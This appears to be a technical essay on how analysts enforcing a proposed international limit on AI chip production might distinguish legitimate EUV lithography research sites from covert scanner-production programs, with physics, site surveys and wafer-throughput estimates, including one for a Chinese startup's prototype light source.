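# Telling EUV Research from Production Lithography Programs

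## What has to be decided, and the lithography behind it

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest layers of the most advanced computer chips. It uses light with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometers, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines for it. Researchers at universities and national laboratories use the same light for work that never leads to a chip for sale.

Suppose governments had agreed to limit how many AI chips the world makes, and one of their analysts learned of an undeclared EUV installation. The analyst would have to put it in one of three classes. A research site uses EUV light to study materials, optics or masks and is not developing a scanner, the machine that projects a chip pattern onto a silicon wafer. A tool-building program is trying to combine a light source, optics and moving stages into a working scanner, for whatever purpose. A production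 program is a tool-building program that also aims to build reliable scanners repeatedly, for making chips in volume. Only a production program could break the limit on a significant scale, but in its early years it may look a lot like an ordinary laboratory.

### From tin droplet to wafer

The classes differ mostly in which parts of a scanner a site has and how well those parts work together. A lithography machine is essentially a projector, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. Light picks up a pattern from a plate called a mask (or reticle), and optics shrink the pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film called the resist. The machine then moves the wafer and prints another copy beside the first.

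An EUV machine makes its light from tin. A generator ejects molten droplets about 25 microns across at 70 meters per second, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*, and a laser hits each droplet twice. A weak pulse flattens the droplet, then a much stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms lose up to 13 electrons each and emit a broad spectrum that includes EUV, as Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* describes. ASML's machines repeat this 50,000 times a second to produce enough light for manufacturing. Only around 5% of the laser energy leaves the source as usable EUV, according to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, an online explainer.

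The collector, a curved mirror shaped like the inside of a headlight, sits right behind the plasma, gathers the light and sends it toward the scanner. It is in the hottest and dirtiest part of the machine, where tin debris would soon ruin it, so operators feed in hydrogen, which reacts with the tin to form a gas that pumps remove. Bits&Chips reports that ASML's sources now typically run for well over a year before the collector needs replacing. Someone who needs EUV light for occasional experiments can accept a mirror that fails much sooner.

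The collector focuses the light to a point at the border between source and scanner, as the trade journalist van Gerven (2017) notes. Engineers call this point the intermediate focus and measure usable source power there. A figure taken at the plasma is much higher because it includes light that the collector misses or absorbs. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* assumes that the 15 watts a Chinese startup advertised in 2026 was measured at the plasma.

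Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air, according to *What EUV lithography is* by TRUMPF, which makes the lasers. Lenses are therefore useless, and the light travels the rest of the way from mirror to mirror in a large vacuum chamber. A first group of mirrors, the illuminator, shapes the beam and spreads it over the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with an absorbing pattern on its surface for one layer of the chip. A second group, the projection optics, reduces the pattern fourfold and focuses it on the wafer.

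How small a feature these optics can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

$$CD = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $CD$ is the smallest printable dimension, $\lambda$ the wavelength, and $NA$ the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in. The factor $k_1$ covers everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. ASML gives a resolution of 13 nm for its NXE:3400C, whose aperture is 0.33, so $k_1$ is about 0.32. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use a wavelength of 193 nm, resolve 38 nm. Chipmakers can print finer features with them by exposing a layer several times, so even a perfect count of EUV machines would miss some advanced chip production.

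The 300 mm wafer sits on a stage that moves in step with the mask while the light sweeps over both. The mask moves four times as fast as the wafer because its pattern is printed at a quarter of its size. The largest area that one sweep can print is the full field, which is 26 mm by 33 mm on a standard scanner. ASML assumes 96 of these fields per wafer when it states the speed of its NXE:3400B. According to Vonk's *ASML innovates with the future in mind*, an article in a Dutch student magazine, the stages have ten times the acceleration of a Formula 1 car and are positioned to within a nanometer. Exposing a test patch of resist does not require stages this fast and accurate.

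Three more quantities describe a scanner's performance. Dose is the light energy that the resist needs per unit of area, in millijoules per square centimeter. At 30 mJ/cm², a full field needs about a quarter of a joule. A higher dose requires a longer exposure or a stronger source, so a wafers-per-hour figure means little without the dose. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C*, that machine processes at least 170 wafers an hour at 20 mJ/cm² and at least 135 at 30 mJ/cm². The rate falls by less than the dose rises because moving and exchanging wafers takes the same time at any dose.

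Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lands on the layer beneath it. A chip has many layers, and a wire that misses its contact is useless however sharply it was printed. In *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*, van Gerven gives an overlay of 0.9 nm, the width of a few silicon atoms, for the NXE:3800E, a recent production model. That figure holds between different machines, so a factory can print one layer on one scanner and the next on another. Overlay doesn't matter to a laboratory that prints a single layer on a blank wafer.

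Availability is the share of time a machine is fit to expose wafers. In July 2016, ASML announced that five machines at customers' sites had averaged more than 80% availability over four weeks, and that one site was exposing over 1,200 wafers a day (Photonics Media, *EUV Exposure Tool*, 2016). That is about 50 wafers an hour around the clock. Even so, ASML was offering that model to customers who were still preparing for manufacturing.

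A site can have several of these parts and still be far from having a scanner. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each of ASML's EUV machines contains more than 100,000 components and that the company relies on 5,100 suppliers. Much of the difficulty is getting everything to work at once, for months, so an analyst cannot settle the question by finding a tin plasma and a few good mirrors.

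### Why anyone would need to know

Several groups have proposed agreements to limit AI chip production, though no such agreement exists and no inspectorate is looking for scanners. Some of the proposals depend on knowing where advanced chips come from.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft an unusually specific agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans, largely by controlling the chips it needs. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chip plants and key inputs to production, partly to ensure "that unmonitored supply chains are not established". Plants that it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Transfers of AI chipmaking equipment, even between members,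 would need the consensus of an executive council. The council could also cap total annual output, so that no country could build up spare capacity, withdraw, and race ahead before others reacted. In their notes, Scher and colleagues list EUV machines among the inputs to monitor first and name ASML as the sole maker. They also say that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could support such limits by counting a plant's lithography machines, which would put an upper bound on the chips it can make. The method is attractive because scanners are few and large, but it works only for known scanners. A complete register of ASML's deliveries would omit machines built by other makers, and the paper itself lists hidden manufacturing capability as the obvious way around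 plant inspections.

A hidden scanner would also undermine efforts to track chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centers, in part because the supply chain is narrow. If a country had its own unmonitored scanners and the other equipment a chip factory needs, its chips would never enter the tracking system.

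The proposals cover this gap unevenly. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them and found that two include both production caps and export controls on chipmaking equipment, while three others include inspections of chip plants. So by their count, no proposal combines a cap with plant inspections, although Scher and colleagues leave their monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

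Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a finding of "research site" might not settle the matter. Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and its examples include advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips. The technical body would classify such work as either controlled, which means monitored, or prohibited. A group that measures telescope mirrors would presumably be left alone, while a group that develops a better resist for chipmaking might have to report its work, though that is still very different from being accused of running a secret scanner program.

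### Whether a hidden program is a realistic worry

Koopmanschap and Barten think covert factories cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because plants of the necessary size and complexity are infeasible to build in secret. They expect this to remain true in the coming years. They worry more about later, because as dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power, simpler and smaller factories might suffice, and a government could hide those. Even then, they argue, hidden data centers would be harder to find than hidden factories. All this seems plausible, though they offer no figures for the claim about factories.

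The claim is also about whole factories, and a scanner is only one machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a secret prototype in Shenzhen that generates EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The Russian-language article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the Huawei executive Richard Yu was telling international media, without giving a date, that China is developing its own EUV equipment. There is no agreement for this work to breach, but the two reports suggest that China may eventually have a working EUV scanner of its own.

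How soon it could matter is uncertain. Based on ASML's own history, Low and colleagues expect commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports that Korean specialists are similarly doubtful about the next ten years. Low and colleagues also forecast commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV machines, the most advanced of the older type, for the mid-2030s. About a month later, a state-backed Shanghai company was reported to have begun mass-producing them, according to two unnamed people (ChinaTechNews, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, 2026). A first batch is not yet commercial scale, so the forecast may still hold, and DUV is the easier technology. Still, it would be unwise to plan a verification regime on the assumption that Chinese EUV will not arrive until the late 2030s.

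The two views are compatible, because a country could have a working scanner years before it had a factory to put it in. An analyst's judgment would be most useful during those years.

### Two ways of being wrong

The analyst can miss a real production program by classifying it as research or as tool-building with no prospect of volume production. The analyst can also raise a false alarm by concluding that a site belongs to an undeclared production program when it does not. A false alarm is possible even when a team really is building a scanner, if it wants the scanner only for experiments.

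It is hard to make one mistake rarer without making the other more common. If the analyst gives every site a score $s$ for how closely it resembles a production program and reports every site that scores at least $t$, the chance of missing a real program is $P(s < t \mid \text{production})$, and the chance of a false alarm at any other site is $P(s \geq t \mid \text{not production})$. No threshold avoids both errors, because production programs and other sites share lasers, tin, vacuum chambers, mirrors and often people, so their scores overlap. Lowering $t$ catches more programs but falsely flags more laboratories, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires better evidence, which moves the two groups' scores apart.

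A rule to report every site with a tin plasma source would catch any program that copied ASML's method, but also many physicists. A rule to report only sites with full-field optics and working wafer stages would exclude almost all the physicists, but it would miss a production program for as long as its source and optics were still in separate buildings.

The need for early warning makes this harder. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning that is both "early and reliable", but a scanner program becomes easier to recognize as its parts come together, when there is less time left to respond.

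## What legitimate EUV research sites do

Some researchers generate EUV light with a small plasma source on a bench. Many others get it from a synchrotron, a ring in which electrons circulate at nearly the speed of light and radiate when magnets bend their path. A synchrotron supplies light to many experiments at once through separate outlets called beamlines. It is too big to hide, so the analyst will usually know that an EUV beamline exists. Understanding the equipment at the end of the beamline is harder.

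### Printing with crossed beams

EUV interference lithography prints gratings and other repeating patterns by crossing coherent EUV beams, without projection optics. Researchers have done much of the best-known work at XIL-II, a beamline at the Swiss Light Source. *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (Giannopoulos, Mochi and colleagues, 2024) describes its layout. A row of magnets called an undulator makes electrons wiggle and emit EUV light. Mirrors remove unwanted wavelengths, and a pinhole passes only coherent light, whose waves keep in step across the beam. The light then reaches an 80 nm thick silicon nitride membrane with two fine gratings. The gratings deflect two beams toward each other, and a resist-coated wafer records the pattern where they cross.

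The spacing of the printed lines depends on how steeply the beams cross. Suppose each beam reaches the wafer at an angle $\theta$ from the perpendicular, one from the left and one from the right. A step of length $x$ along the wafer advances the phase of one wave by $2\pi x \sin\theta/\lambda$ and sets the other back by the same amount. If both waves have amplitude $A$, the intensity is

$$I(x) = A^2\left|e^{i 2\pi x \sin\theta/\lambda} + e^{-i 2\pi x \sin\theta/\lambda}\right|^2 = 4A^2\cos^2\left(\frac{2\pi x \sin\theta}{\lambda}\right)$$

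A squared cosine repeats whenever its argument grows by $\pi$. The printed period $p$ therefore satisfies $2\pi p \sin\theta/\lambda = \pi$, which gives

$$p = \frac{\lambda}{2\sin\theta}$$

Lithographers usually quote the half-pitch, which is half of $p$ and roughly the width of one line. A half-pitch of 5 nm needs a $\theta$ of about 42 degrees, and the smallest possible half-pitch, at 90 degrees, is about 3.4 nm. Giannopoulos and colleagues printed 5 nm lines by replacing the gratings with two small mirrors, in a device they photographed next to a five-franc coin. ASML's NXE:3400C scanner resolves only 13 nm, so a laboratory's printing 5 nm lines with EUV light is almost no evidence that it has a scanner.

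With gratings, the wavelength cancels out. A grating of period $g$ diffracts its first-order beam at an angle given by $\sin\theta = \lambda/g$, and substituting that into the formula gives $p = g/2$. *Novel hexameric tin carboxylate clusters as efficient negative-tone EUV photoresists*, for example, used grating pairs with half-pitches from 100 nm down to 32 nm to print lines from 50 nm down to 16 nm.

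The same formula shows why the method is useless for making ordinary chips. Two beams crossing at one angle print a single period over the whole area where they overlap, so lines cannot end early or turn corners. Extra beams produce holes, pillars and some elaborate arrays, but a chip layer is mostly irregular wiring. Memory chips come closest because they have large regular arrays, but they also need irregular circuits around the edges.

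This rule may not hold forever. In EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026), researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory report work on "computational EUV interference lithography for arbitrary pattern formation". They are also building an interference station with colleagues at Berkeley. But the small printed area would remain a problem. A typical exposure at XIL-II covers about 100 by 100 microns, or 0.01 mm². Covering one full field would take some 86,000 exposures, each aligned with its neighbors to within nanometers.

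Resist makers don't mind any of this, because they only need to know how a material behaves. The image has the same contrast at every line spacing and stays sharp over a wide range of distances from the mask, so a bad result is more likely to come from the resist than from the tool. The tool also has no expensive projection mirrors to spoil. EUV light breaks up resist molecules and releases gases that can contaminate optics, so a scanner's owner would not want an untried chemical inside. *Approaching Angstrom-Scale Resolution in Lithography* used XIL-II partly because it tolerates such contamination. Some of the paper's dose tests exposed the resist through an open frame, without printing a pattern.

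In *EUV photoresists for the sub-10 nm node*, Buitrago, Meeuwissen and colleagues describe a screening campaign. They tested 52 chemically amplified resists, in which each absorbed photon sets off a chain of reactions, and found that 47 could resolve lines at a half-pitch of 16 nm. They compared the better ones on the dose needed, line roughness and tolerance for dose errors. These properties trade off against one another, since a resist that needs less light tends to print rougher or blurrier lines. At 13 nm, few candidates did well on all of them.

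Several of the people who did this work were from ASML. Even ASML was testing resists on a beamline without a scanner because, according to the slides, access to scanners was limited and expensive. Company involvement is routine at such sites, so treating industrial money as a warning sign would flag most of the field. *Extreme Ultraviolet Photoresponse of Organotin-Based Photoresists with Borate Counteranions* (Evrard, Sadegh and colleagues, 2024) lists chemists from the Japanese company Nippon Shokubai alongside Dutch, Swiss and Italian researchers. PiBond, a maker of lithography materials, has licensed technology from the Paul Scherrer Institute, which runs the Swiss Light Source, according to the institute's *New process for the production of semiconductors*.

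XIL-II is available again after a long closure. *SLS 2.0* (Braun, Willmott and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Swiss Light Source shut down for a rebuild on 30 September 2023 and reached its full beam current again in April 2025. XIL-II kept its old undulator. NFFA, a European network that arranges access to such facilities, had told users that the technique would be unavailable until further notice. The Paul Scherrer Institute (2026) now lists XIL-II among the beamlines taking proposals for March to August 2027, which an international committee ranks on scientific merit.

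Asia has similar research sites. Li, Qi and colleagues used beamline 08U1B at the Shanghai synchrotron to print lines at a half-pitch of 15 nm, down from about 25 nm in the beamline's earlier work. They wrote the gratings with an electron beam and exposed each patch of resist for between half a minute and two minutes. They list beamline BL09B at NewSUBARU in Japan and the Pohang Light Source in South Korea as doing similar work. They don't list a beamline in Taiwan, but that doesn't prove there is none, and Taiwan's chipmakers would have an obvious reason to want one.

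### Measuring mirrors and films

Other beamlines don't print anything. In a reflectometer, a narrow beam of one chosen wavelength strikes a mirror, and a detector compares the light that comes off with the light that went in. Researchers repeat this at many angles, wavelengths and points on the surface. To measure a resist they pass the beam through a thin film of it. If the film has thickness $d$ and transmits a fraction $T$ of the light, its absorption coefficient follows from

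$$T = e^{-\alpha d}$$

The output in both cases is a table of numbers. With no mask and no image, the beam could at most burn a featureless spot into the resist.

Small differences in these numbers matter a lot in EUV optics because losses multiply from mirror to mirror. If light reflects off ten mirrors, raising the reflectivity of each from 68% to 69% delivers about 16% more light. Mirror coaters and mask makers therefore use such beamlines, and astronomers use them to test telescope mirrors. A secret scanner program would need the same measurements. The measurements can't show whose mirrors are being tested, but a record of the samples might.

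The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards laboratory, does this work at its SURF III synchrotron. Its researchers are preparing a new reflectometry facility there with higher throughput and expanding their calibration of EUV detectors, according to EUV Litho's abstracts. Another NIST group reports waits of weeks or months for detector calibrations at synchrotrons, and is developing a portable instrument so that users can calibrate detectors in their own laboratories. An honest laboratory therefore has a good reason to acquire its own EUV source, though outsiders might mistake this for a wish for secrecy.

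Pohang scientists measure how carbon nanotube pellicles, thin membranes that keep dust off a mask, transmit and scatter EUV light and withstand heat. *Strategic ALS projects reach key milestones*, from Berkeley's Advanced Light Source, describes a new chamber at the synchrotron that measures chip features by scattering soft X-rays, which are next to EUV in the spectrum, so a site with advanced chips in its vacuum chambers may only be measuring them.

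### Projecting small pieces of a real pattern

A micro-exposure tool is the research instrument that most resembles a scanner. It projects real mask patterns through curved mirrors onto resist, so users can print corners, line ends and isolated features that crossed beams cannot make. Resist developers use it to study those features before they have access to a scanner with comparable optics.

The best-known example is at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its current instrument, the MET5, is usually quoted as having a numerical aperture of 0.5 and a printed field of about 200 by 30 microns. By the Rayleigh criterion, with the same $k_1$ of 0.32 that ASML achieves at an aperture of 0.33, the MET5 should resolve about 8.6 nm, which is finer than the scanners that make most advanced chips today can resolve.

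The tiny field makes this possible, because keeping an image sharp over a fraction of a millimeter takes far simpler optics than doing so over a strip 26 mm wide. But a field of 200 by 30 microns covers only 0.006 mm², and a full field is about 143,000 times larger. The tool also exposes one spot at a time and doesn't scan. It could print a few test transistors, but not a processor in any reasonable time, even if someone found a way to join the pieces.

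A micro-exposure tool is harder for an analyst to classify than an interference beamline because the site's staff have had to acquire or align aspheric EUV mirrors, hold a reflective mask in vacuum and focus a real pattern, all of which a scanner team must also learn. The most useful question for an inspector is how large a field the projection optics can print, because enlarging the field requires replacing the optics.

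### Looking at masks

A defect in a mask appears in every field the scanner prints from that mask. Some defects lie under the surface of the mask's reflective coating, where ordinary light or an electron beam can miss them, so mask makers want to inspect masks at the wavelength the scanner uses, which is called actinic inspection.

An EUV mask microscope, such as SHARP at Berkeley, illuminates a small part of the mask and forms a magnified image of it on a camera, whereas a scanner's optics shrink the pattern. According to an abstract by Laura Waller in EUV Litho's collection, her group uses SHARP to take pictures at several focus settings. From these, the group calculates how brightly the mask reflects light and how it shifts the light's phase, and so recovers the effects of the pattern's thickness. The group also combines images taken under different illumination to get a wide view at high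 resolution.

An EUV mask microscope can also work without a lens. The Paul Scherrer Institute runs one called RESCAN (Mochi, 2021, *EUV interference lithography and metrology at PSI*). It records the light scattered by the mask, and a computer reconstructs the image. With or without a lens, the light ends at a detector, the instrument contains no wafer or resist, and turning it into a printer would require a different optical system.

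Mask microscopes used to be tied to large research facilities, but companies now sell actinic instruments. In the workshop abstracts, the American firm EUV Tech presents a commercial tool for measuring masks with EUV light and says it offers methods previously confined to scientific facilities. EUV Litho's *List of Accepted Papers* (2026) includes a combined mask-review and measurement tool from E-Sol and a tin-plasma source that Gigaphoton, a Japanese maker of lithography lasers, is developing for mask inspection. A building with that source would contain a laser, tin droplets or some other tin target, a collector and EUV masks, which are much the same things an analyst would expect to find in the front half of a scanner. But inspection depends on brightness, meaning power per unit of emitting area and solid angle, while a scanner depends on total power.

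### Plasma sources on the bench

Laboratories without a synchrotron can make EUV light themselves. RWTH Aachen University in Germany has a compact exposure system whose source creates plasma with an electrical discharge instead of a laser. Lüttgenau's *In-lab EUV Dual Beamline for industrial and scientific applications* reports that one configuration prints 2 by 2 mm fields with a resolution of 28 nm and the other prints 5 by 5 mm fields with a resolution of 35 nm. Users can cover up to 64 by 64 mm by repeating exposures.

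Those fields are about 670 and 4,200 times larger than Berkeley's, so field size alone doesn't separate research tools from serious projection tools. The Aachen system gets its large area by printing only repeating patterns. When a single wavelength lights a grating, images of the grating form behind it at distances that depend on the wavelength. With a range of wavelengths, the images blur into a pattern that stays constant as the wafer moves away. This method, achromatic Talbot lithography, suits plasma light, which spans a wider range of wavelengths than light from an undulator.

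A strong laser fired into a gas can also produce coherent EUV light, though very little of it. Researchers in Jena, Germany, report 3 microwatts at 13.5 nm in the 2026 workshop abstracts, which they say is more than ten times the previous best for this kind of source. At that power, it would take almost three hours to expose one square centimeter of resist to a dose of 30 mJ/cm², though small test patches need much less time. imec, a Belgian research center that also works with ASML on full scanners, has used a laser-driven source to print lines with a 20 nm period. According to *imec demonstrates 20nm pitch line space resist imaging*, imec was then installing a second interference beamline that accepts 300 mm wafers, with exposures of a few seconds each. Chip factories use wafers of that size, but a verification rule that treated 300 mm wafer handling as proof of a scanner would have wrongly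 flagged imec's resist tests.

Exposure stations often include an outgassing test, which measures the gases that resist gives off under EUV light. Li and colleagues describe the Shanghai beamline's equipment for this test: a mass spectrometer that identifies the gases and a pressure gauge that shows how much has come off during the exposure. Resist makers need this data to sell to chip factories, regardless of who built the factories' scanners.

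Some laboratories with plasma sources study the plasma itself and do not expose anything. At the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, the SparkLight facility fires an infrared laser at a moving wire coated in tin. The physicists measure the EUV spectrum and the density and temperature of the plasma's electrons, and they simulate the fast ions that the plasma throws off. They openly describe this work as support for next-generation lithography. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also does national security research, plans to install a powerful new laser in a dedicated facility to produce EUV light and X-rays. Many analysts would worry if a rival government announced the same plan. Neither project has anything resembling a wafer stage or projection optics, although the results could help someone design a better source.

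### How many sites there are

No public register of EUV research installations seems to exist, so any count has to come from papers, web pages and conference programs. A workable rule is to count each site with some sign of working EUV equipment once, however many instruments it has. This excludes companies, planned facilities such as those at Brookhaven and Livermore, and groups that only run simulations or have others expose their resists.

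Eight sites appear in sources other than the 2026 workshop: the ones in Switzerland, Shanghai, Japan, Pohang, Berkeley, Aachen and Belgium described above, and the Australian Synchrotron, the subject of *Evaluation of the X-ray/EUV Nanolithography Facility at AS through wavefront propagation simulations*. The workshop's abstracts and list of papers add twelve more. The only evidence for some of these is the title of a talk, and one or two may use another facility's light source.

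| Country | Found outside the workshop | Added from the workshop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Berkeley | NIST, Princeton, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, UC San Diego | 5 |
| Germany | Aachen | Jena, PTB (the national metrology institute) | 3 |
| Japan | NewSUBARU | Kyushu University, Hokkaido University | 3 |
| South Korea | Pohang | Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science, Kyung Hee University | 3 |
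| Netherlands | – | ARCNL (a lithography research center), TNO (an applied research organization) | 2 |
| Switzerland | Paul Scherrer Institute | – | 1 |
| Belgium | imec | – | 1 |
| China | Shanghai | – | 1 |
| Australia | Australian Synchrotron | – | 1 |
| All | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Twenty sites is a minimum, but the overlap between the two searches allows a rough estimate of the total. Four of the eight sites found elsewhere (Berkeley, the Paul Scherrer Institute, Pohang and the University of Hyogo, which runs NewSUBARU) also sent speakers to the workshop. If about half of all sites send speakers to the workshop, and 16 appear in its program, there should be about 32 in the world. Eight sites are a tiny sample, though, and the 95% confidence interval for four out of eight runs from 16% to 84%, which would allow anything from 20 sites to about 100.

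The correction also wrongly assumes that every site is equally likely to send a speaker. The list of papers includes no Chinese institution. China's total of one is surely too low, and China is the country where an inspectorate would most need to know what normal EUV research looks like. A real baseline would have to come from governments' own declarations.

### What an inspector would see

Most of the obvious signs of an EUV scanner also appear at some research sites, in some cases for reasons unrelated to scanners. Traces of tin in a vacuum chamber may come from resist rather than a plasma source, because many of the newest resists contain tin, including those that Evrard and colleagues studied. Precise positioning doesn't prove that a site has a scanner either, since the Shanghai group controls its sample holder with a laser interferometer.

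The features that research tools lack are more informative but harder to see from outside. An analyst with satellite pictures, purchase records and a few job advertisements would learn mainly about the first six features in the table below, which are the ones that cause false alarms. Checking the last column generally requires getting inside or obtaining detailed specifications. "Varies" means that some installations of the kind have the feature and others don't.

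| Installation | 13.5 nm light | Multilayer mirrors | Vacuum | Tin | Cleanroom | Resist | What it lacks compared with a scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference beamline | Yes | Not needed to form the pattern | Yes | Only in some resists | Usually | Yes | Projection optics, chip-pattern masks, synchronized stages, overlay between layers |
| Metrology beamline | Yes | Often, as samples | Yes | Only in some samples | Varies | As samples | Any means of printing a pattern |
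| Micro-exposure tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies with source and resist | Usually | Yes | Full-field optics, synchronized scanning, fast wafer exchange |
| Mask microscope | Yes | Yes, at least in the mask | Yes | Only with a tin-plasma source | Usually | No | Wafer stage and optics that reduce the pattern |
| Laboratory plasma source | Yes | Varies | Yes | Often | Varies | Varies | Full-field projection optics, synchronized stages, overlay between layers |

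## How many wafers a light source could expose

Companies that develop EUV sources usually advertise the power of their sources, so an analyst may know it long before anyone visits the site. Power limits output because a scanner cannot expose wafers faster than the source supplies light, however good its stages and optics are. The analyst can convert watts into wafers per hour with a short calculation.

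### From watts to wafers

Besides exposing the resist, a scanner spends a roughly fixed time on each wafer exchanging it, measuring it and moving from one field to the next. With this overhead included, the number of wafers exposed per hour is

$$W = \frac{3600}{t_0 + \dfrac{D A}{\eta P}}$$

Here $t_0$ is the overhead per wafer in seconds, $D$ the dose, $A$ the exposed area, $P$ the power at the intermediate focus, and $\eta$ the fraction of that power that reaches the wafer.

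ASML does not disclose how much light reaches the wafer, according to Heise's *EUV Lithography*, but the company's test results allow an estimate. *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM* (Fomenkov, 2016), a set of slides by an ASML engineer, reports that the NXE:3350B scanner exposed 85 wafers an hour with 125 W at the intermediate focus. The test used a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and 96 full fields per wafer. Those fields total 824 cm², more than the wafer's area, because the outermost ones extend past its edge. Each wafer therefore needed 16.5 joules of light.

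At 85 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 42.4 seconds. If 17 of those seconds were overhead, the machine delivered its 16.5 joules in the other 25.4, which is 0.65 W at the wafer. Dividing by 125 W gives an $\eta$ of 0.52%. Such a low value is plausible because ten reflections at 68% each would leave only about 2% of the light, and a scanner has other losses too.

The 17-second overhead is an assumption. If the true overhead were 10 seconds, $\eta$ would be 0.41%, and if it were 25 seconds, $\eta$ would be 0.76%. In the same slides, ASML also expected more than 125 wafers an hour from 250 W at the same dose. If that figure is taken as exactly 125, the two data points give an overhead of 15 seconds and an $\eta$ of 0.49%, close to the assumed values. In a third result, not used in the fit, ASML's factory exposed 1,368 wafers in one day with a source of about 80 W. The formula gives 1,526 for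 a machine that never stops, so the result would match a machine that ran for 90% of the day.

As a rule of thumb for a scanner like ASML's of 2016, each watt at the intermediate focus adds about 1.1 wafers an hour when the source is weak and overhead is a small part of the cycle. Overhead takes up more of the cycle as power rises, and it limits output to 212 wafers an hour however strong the source. Exposure and overhead take equal time at about 190 W, so more light is the best way to raise output below that power and faster stages are the best way above it.

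### What a synchrotron beamline could print

XIL-II, the Swiss interference beamline, is a useful first case because its operators publish its intensity. PSI's *XIL-II (X09LB)*, the beamline's page at the Paul Scherrer Institute, gives a flux of 3 × 10¹⁵ photons per second per square centimeter over a spot of 5 by 5 mm. Each photon carries 92 electronvolts, so the power is

$$P = 3\times10^{15} \times 0.25 \times 92 \times 1.6\times10^{-19} \approx 0.011\ \text{W}$$

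This is 11 milliwatts. The light doesn't have to pass through a scanner's mirrors, so $\eta$ could in principle be 100%. Even then, delivering 16.5 joules to a wafer would take 25 minutes.

The gratings waste most of the light. Giannopoulos and colleagues report that the membrane carrying the gratings absorbs about half. They don't give a figure for how much of the remainder the gratings send into the useful beams, but they describe the efficiency as limited and say it drops dramatically for half-pitches below 10 nm. If the gratings send a tenth of the remaining light into them, 5% of the original light reaches the pattern, and one wafer takes about 8 hours.

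Even the 8-hour figure assumes that the whole beam ends up in the pattern. A typical exposure covers only 0.01 mm² and takes about 9 seconds at 5% efficiency. Filling 96 full fields with patches of that size would take over 8 million exposures, or more than two years, not counting the time to move between them. Larger gratings would greatly shorten this. The two-mirror version uses neither the membrane nor gratings, so it comes closer to the 25-minute figure. However, each mirror device prints only one line spacing, and the contrast drops with distance from the center of the pattern because the light contains a small range of wavelengths.

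After all that time, the wafer would have stripes but no circuits. So the formula gives the most wafers a source could expose if it had everything else a scanner needs, and XIL-II has almost none of that equipment.

### Fifteen watts, but where?

In October 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. HK01's *挑戰ASML壟斷？*, a Hong Kong news report, says the company was founded in 2024 and builds on research at Tsinghua University's gas discharge plasma laboratory. Its investors include a fund linked to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Staff at the fair said the source could already be used for exposure tests.

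In *中 EUV 광원 시제품 국산화율 90%…양산까지 3~5년*, 배 reports the specifications given on the company's website. A 1,000 W laser fires 1,000 to 20,000 times a second. More than 2% of the laser's energy becomes EUV light, the EUV output exceeds 15 W, and the source has run continuously for over 100 hours.

Langdao's light source probably delivers less than a fortieth of the power of ASML's machines, which have about 600 W at the intermediate focus. Tom's Hardware assumes that Langdao's advertised 15 W is the power at the plasma, and Langdao's own specifications support this. A 1,000 W laser with a conversion efficiency of 2% produces 20 W of EUV at the plasma, close to the advertised 15 W. To have 15 W left at the intermediate focus, the source would need a collector that delivers three quarters of the light or a conversion efficiency far above 2%.

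Fomenkov's slides show how much of the light a good collector delivers. ASML calculated the power of its sources as

$$P = P_{\text{laser}} \times CE \times T \times (1 - r)$$

where $CE$ is the conversion efficiency, $T$ the fraction of the EUV light that gets from the plasma to the intermediate focus, and $r$ the share of power that the operator holds in reserve to keep the dose steady. In a 2016 development source, a 20 kW laser with a conversion efficiency of 5.5% made 1,100 W of EUV at the plasma. With a reserve of 10%, that source delivered 210 W, so $T$ was about 21%.

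ASML's collector was 650 mm across and gathered light over 5 steradians, about four fifths of a hemisphere. It reflected on average a little over 40% of what it caught, which leaves roughly a third of the light, and further losses on the way reduce that to a fifth. It would be hard to do much better, and a startup's first collector would probably deliver less.

If a fifth of Langdao's 15 W reached the intermediate focus, a scanner would have 3 W to work with. In a scanner like ASML's of 2016, each wafer would take

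$$17 + \frac{16.5}{0.0052 \times 3} \approx 1{,}070\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 18 minutes, and the machine would expose about 3 wafers an hour. An analyst who took the 15 W at face value would get 16 an hour, nearly five times too many. At 30 mJ/cm², the output would be a little over 2 an hour.

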